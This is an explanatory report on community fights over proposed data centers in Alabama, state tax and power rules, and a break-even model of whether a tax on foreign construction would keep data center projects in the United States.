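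The opponents include Rotenberry, who works for a Democratic congressional campaign, and Rachael Schaffer, a conservative who lives downstream and worries about runoff in the creek behind her house. They say most of their neighbors agree with them. Nick Phillips of Applied Digital said the company would truck away any coolant it had to remove and that the reaction around the county had been "very positive." Brookwood hasn't held a vote that would show which side most residents support.

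Opponents say three data centers could be coming, while Mayor Barger says there is one. The city has rezoned a second parcel for a company with ties to data center development, and the owner of a third shares an address with Provident Data Centers. Neither fact proves that another data center is planned, but residents have good reason to suspect it because officials kept the first one quiet.

Applied Digital is offering much more than developers have offered elsewhere. It promised $270 million in community benefits over 20 years, according to *Tuscaloosa County lands $3.2 billion data center* (Everett, 2026). That is about 8% of the project's cost, compared with 0.03% for the developer's payments in Saline Township, Michigan. But Brookwood also passed a $314.5 million tax break. The promised benefits come to $13.5 million a year, worth only about $168 million today at a 5% discount rate.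 If most of the tax break comes during construction, the public gives up considerably more than it gets from the benefits agreement. The project should also bring in other revenue, though, and the county expects $131.5 million for schools.

In Lowndes County, the fight is over a tax break because the county has no planning and zoning authority. The site is near a campsite from the 1965 civil rights march from Selma to Montgomery. At a commission meeting in August, residents asked for more openness about the project. The commissioners later voted unanimously to support legislation that would let the county plan and zone, according to News From The States. Commissioner Robert Harris thought the bill might succeed if residents pushed for it as hard as they were trying to stop the company.

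Without zoning, the county can refuse an abatement but not a rezoning.

Reports differ on the size of the Lowndes tax break. *‘Our history has always been priced cheap’* (Everett, 2026) reported that the commission was close to approving a $2 billion package for a developer backed by Nvidia. Five weeks later, *Lowndes County Commission sued over data center tax break* (Walter, 2026) reported a second lawsuit over the commission's approval of a $2.7 million break. That amount would be tiny for a project of this kind, so it may be a mistake for $2.7 billion.

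### Alabama's rules on power and taxes

Alabama has no statewide pause like New York's. Marketplace lists Texas, Oregon and New York as states with restrictions, and Oregon's applies only to requests to use state land for data centers. Environmental groups have called for a moratorium on new data centers, according to *Federal Actions and Local Decisions Shape Data Center Expansion*, but local officials in Bessemer, Brookwood and Lowndes County have sided with developers.

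The state has done more about electricity. Proposed data centers could use more power than all of Alabama's homes combined (Hedgepeth, 2026). Alabama Power, the state's largest utility, has guaranteed that residents' bills won't rise as a result. Customers can't easily check that promise without seeing what the data centers have agreed to pay.

In October, Alabama adopted new rules for these power contracts. The old rules treated a data center like any other large industrial customer. The new ones require more disclosure but still let large projects through without a vote, according to *Alabama Sets Stricter Data Center Rules. But There’s a Loophole* (Pillion, 2026). Nearly everyone following the issue considered them an improvement, though several groups said customers would still know too little, according to *Alabama’s New Data Center Rules Still Leave Customers in the Dark* (Pillion,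 2026).

Alabama's legislature also voted to cut tax breaks. House Bill 399 would shorten the longest abatement from 30 years to 20 and require local investments for an extension, according to Tech and Business' *Alabama bill would limit data center tax breaks*. Data centers above 100 MW would start paying some state taxes, including the part of the state property tax that doesn't fund education. The Bessemer and Applied Digital projects would both be far above that threshold.

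The bill went to Governor Kay Ivey, but it isn't clear whether the 20-year limit is in force. *Mystery data center could receive 30-year tax break* (Blevins, 2026) reports that in July the Lowndes County project could still qualify for an abatement of up to 30 years. The old limit may still have applied, or the project may have been able to get an extension.

### How large a tax would have to be

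A tax on foreign construction would change a company's decision if it raised the cost of building abroad above the cost of building at home. The cost at home includes the data center, any extra delay and the risk that a community refuses the project, while the cost abroad includes the data center and the tax.

- H is the cost of building at home.
- m is the number of months of extra delay at home, and r is what each month costs.
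- p is the chance that a community refuses the project, and S is what the company loses if that happens, such as money spent on design, lawyers and land options.
- A is the cost of building abroad.

The two choices cost the same when the tax rate is (H + mr + pS)/A − 1. The foreign site is cheaper if the tax is lower than that, and the company should build at home if it is higher.

At CSIS's figure of $10 million per megawatt, a 100 MW building costs $1 billion. Everything in this example except the cost per megawatt is invented. Suppose the building costs the same in both countries, but the project takes 12 months longer at home, each month of delay costs $20 million, and there is a one-in-four chance of a refusal that costs $40 million. The home site then costs $1 billion for the building, $240 million for the delay and $10 million for the risk of refusal, or $1.25 billion in total. That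 is 25% more than the site abroad, so the break-even tax is 25%.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row of this table changes one thing in the example.

| Change | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Break-even tax |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1,000 + 240 + 10) / 1,000 − 1 | 25% |
| Refusal is certain | (1,000 + 240 + 40) / 1,000 − 1 | 28% |
| A refusal also costs another year | (1,000 + 240 + 70) / 1,000 − 1 | 31% |
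| Delay costs $14 million a month | (1,000 + 168 + 10) / 1,000 − 1 | 18% |
| Home site gets a tax break worth 10% | (900 + 240 + 10) / 1,000 − 1 | 15% |
| Foreign site is six months late too | (1,000 + 240 + 10 − 120) / 1,000 − 1 | 13% |
| Tax covers the chips | (2,170 + 240 + 10) / 2,170 − 1 | 11.5% |

Delay matters much more than refusal in this example, and a refusal becomes expensive when it causes delay. Even a certain refusal adds only three percentage points if the company loses just $40 million and can quickly find another American site.

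Applied Digital's lease gives a rough check on the cost of delay. The tenant agreed to pay about $5.2 billion over 15 years for 210 MW, according to PTC, which is almost $14 million a month for each 100 MW. This figure may overstate a landlord's loss, because a late opening mostly postpones the rent, and could understate the loss to the tenant, which presumably expects to earn more from the computers than it pays in rent.

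The 10% tax break is about the size of Brookwood's. In the example, it lowers the break-even tax from 25% to 15%, so a local tax break and a federal tax on foreign sites have much the same effect. But local and state taxpayers pay for the tax break, while the company and perhaps its customers pay the tax on foreign sites.

Foreign sites also have delays, such as Google's halted work in Finland. A six-month delay abroad halves the time a company saves by avoiding a 12-month delay at home, which leaves it much less reason to go abroad.

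#### Including the chips

Whether the tax covers chips matters as much as most of the other assumptions. If chips are 54% of the total cost, as CSIS estimates, and the $1 billion building is the other 46%, the total is about $2.17 billion. The company still saves $250 million by going abroad, but a tax that covers chips applies to more than twice as much spending. A rate of 11.5% would cancel the saving, and at 25% the company would owe about $540 million in tax.

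The real figure is probably lower than 11.5%, because the other 46% also has to cover storage and networking equipment. CSIS says this equipment and the servers together cost far more than the building. If they cost $3 billion for a 100 MW site, the break-even tax would be about 6%.

If the company had already bought $1.17 billion of chips that lost a fifth of their value each year, a 12-month delay at home would cost another $234 million. The break-even tax on the $2.17 billion site would rise from 11.5% to about 22%. A company can avoid much of this loss by ordering chips later or using them at another site.

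#### When the calculation doesn't work

The calculation assumes that the company can do the same work in either country. Data residency rules sometimes prevent this, and the company would then have to pay the tax, rent from someone else or give up the customers those rules cover.

It also assumes that the company expects to pay. If managers see a one-in-five chance that the government will collect, they will treat a 25% tax as one of about 5% in their plans. At those odds, the threatened rate would have to be 125% to have the same effect as a certain tax of 25%. Given Trump's legal obstacles, the threat alone probably wouldn't move many projects, unless companies worry more about his power over their chips.

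### Where refused projects go

Most refused projects with a known outcome stayed close to where they were first proposed. If local refusals send construction abroad, some refused projects should reappear in other countries.

| Project | Setback | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Tract, Arizona | Developer withdrew in May 2024 | Similar project nearby, announced that August |
| DC Blox, Henrico County, Virginia | Developer withdrew after objections | Smaller building on another part of the site |
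| Pima County, Arizona | Tucson refused annexation and water | Same site, with air cooling |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Township refused rezoning | Same site, after a lawsuit |
| Project Jarvis, Florida | Planning board voted against it | No new site known |
| Peculiar, Missouri | City moved to take data centers out of its zoning | No new site known |
| Landover, Maryland | Community campaign blocked it | No new site known |

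The Maryland project was a $5 billion data center on the site of a demolished shopping mall in Prince George's County. Abamu (2026), in *An unexpected activist emerged to help block a $5 billion data center*, reported that one of the campaign's leaders, Taylor Frazier McCollum, had lived less than a mile away. Even that project may still go ahead, because Abamu describes the data center as still a possibility.

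A developer that changes sites may move only to a neighboring town. In Alabama, a data center developer asked the mayor of Childersburg to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the city attorney advised against it. The developer now has tentative plans for neighboring Wilsonville, WBHM reported. It isn't clear that the agreement was the reason for the move, or that Childersburg would have refused the data center.

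None of the seven projects in the table is known to have moved abroad. This is only weak evidence that refusals don't push construction overseas, because the sample is small, three outcomes are missing, and companies don't have to announce that a foreign data center replaces a canceled American one.

Tracking developers may also miss the cloud companies that rent from them, which matter most. A developer such as Applied Digital finds the land, puts up the building and rents it to a cloud company. If a town refuses, the developer may look for another site in the same state, while the tenant rents space in Norway or Malaysia. The developer's next project would then seem to show that the work had stayed in the United States, even though the tenant's computers had gone abroad. Cloud companies' leases would be better evidence than developers' land purchases, but tenants often keep their names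 secret.

For now, a move within the United States seems much more likely. Developers have thousands of other American sites in progress. Prisco (2026) found in *Data center site selection strategy update*, a note from the law firm Nixon Peabody, that laws, regulation and community action now shape the choice of American sites as much as access to power does. The firm sells advice on these problems, so it has a reason to emphasize them. But its note covers the decision most developers face after a refusal, which is where else in the country to build.

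This could change if large states stopped building at the same time. A developer can easily replace one site in Maryland, but a long halt in Texas would affect several gigawatts at once, and other states might not have enough spare power for all of it.

### Whether companies would really leave

Companies can also benefit from threatening to leave, even if they stay. In December 2024, the Biden administration was reportedly considering giving large technology companies federal land for data centers, priority access to electricity and permission to exceed pollution limits. The companies had reportedly threatened to move to the Middle East if they didn't get what they wanted. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that opposes concentrated corporate power, accused them in the group's *The White House Must Not Give Into Big Tech’s Data Center Extortion* (2024)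 of trying to "extort the federal government".

The group was responding to press reports and had no special knowledge of the companies' plans. But its suspicion is reasonable, because a company gains from saying it might leave whether or not it would, and officials usually can't see what the foreign site would cost.

The break-even calculation shows when the threat is a bluff. If the foreign site in the example cost $1.3 billion instead of $1 billion, building at home would be cheaper even with the delay and the risk of refusal. The company would stay without any tax or concession, so officials who gave it a tax break would lose revenue without changing its decision.

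The Gulf projects announced in May 2025 give some support to both sides. They show that the Middle East was a real option. But the companies went there even though the federal government was trying to make building at home easier, which suggests that concessions at home don't necessarily keep data centers in the United States.

There is good evidence that electric power matters when companies choose a site. Google, for example, chose a former coal plant in Alabama and well-connected sites in Finland. Slow permits matter too, because each month of delay is expensive. But this evidence mostly explains why a company prefers one site to another. It doesn't show that the company would leave the United States if a particular town or agency refused it.

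A developer may have a real problem getting power and still exaggerate how easily it could build in Abu Dhabi. On the available evidence, officials should take complaints about power and delay seriously but ask for proof before paying a company to stay in the country.

Local governments usually face a different threat. Phillips told Marketplace that Applied Digital wants "to go where we're wanted", which implies that it can go somewhere else. In Brookwood's case, that could easily be another Alabama town. House Bill 399 would weaken this kind of pressure within the state, because no county could start by offering a 30-year tax break, but a developer could still ask for a better offer in Georgia or Mississippi.
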